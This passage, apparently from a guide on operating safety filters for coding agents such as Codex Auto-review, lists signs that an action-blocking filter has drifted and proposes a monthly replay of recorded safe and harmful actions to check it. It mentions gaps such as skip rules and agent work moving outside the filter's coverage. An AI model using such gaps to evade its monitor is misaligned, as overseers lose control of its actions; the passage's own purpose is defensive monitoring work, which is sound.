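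- The share of actions it blocks changes in a week when nobody released anything.
- The provider replaces the model behind it. At the end of August, OpenAI deprecated GPT-5.4 for people who use Codex through a ChatGPT login, and Vaughan pointed out that Auto-review was still running on a version of that model.
- Users keep adding rules that let commands skip the check, or more of the agent's work moves to places the filter doesn't cover.
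- Exceptions for a particular project remain after the project has ended.
- Someone has edited the filter's instructions for another reason, such as to make them shorter.
- The error rates that people quote describe an old version. Anthropic's August comparison with Codex has a footnote saying that OpenAI had released a new Auto-review the week before, which could change the results.
- Nobody can say who chose the present threshold or what cost ratio it assumes.

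Most of these can also have innocent explanations. For example, if the agent improves and proposes fewer dangerous actions, the filter will block less at the same threshold. To check, the team can run a fixed set of recorded actions, both safe and harmful, through the filter every month. If the verdicts on those recordings change, the filter has changed, and the team should either restore the old setting or review the new one like any other proposal. If the verdicts stay the same while the live block rate changes, the mix of proposed actions has changed, and the team needs to estimate the base rate again.
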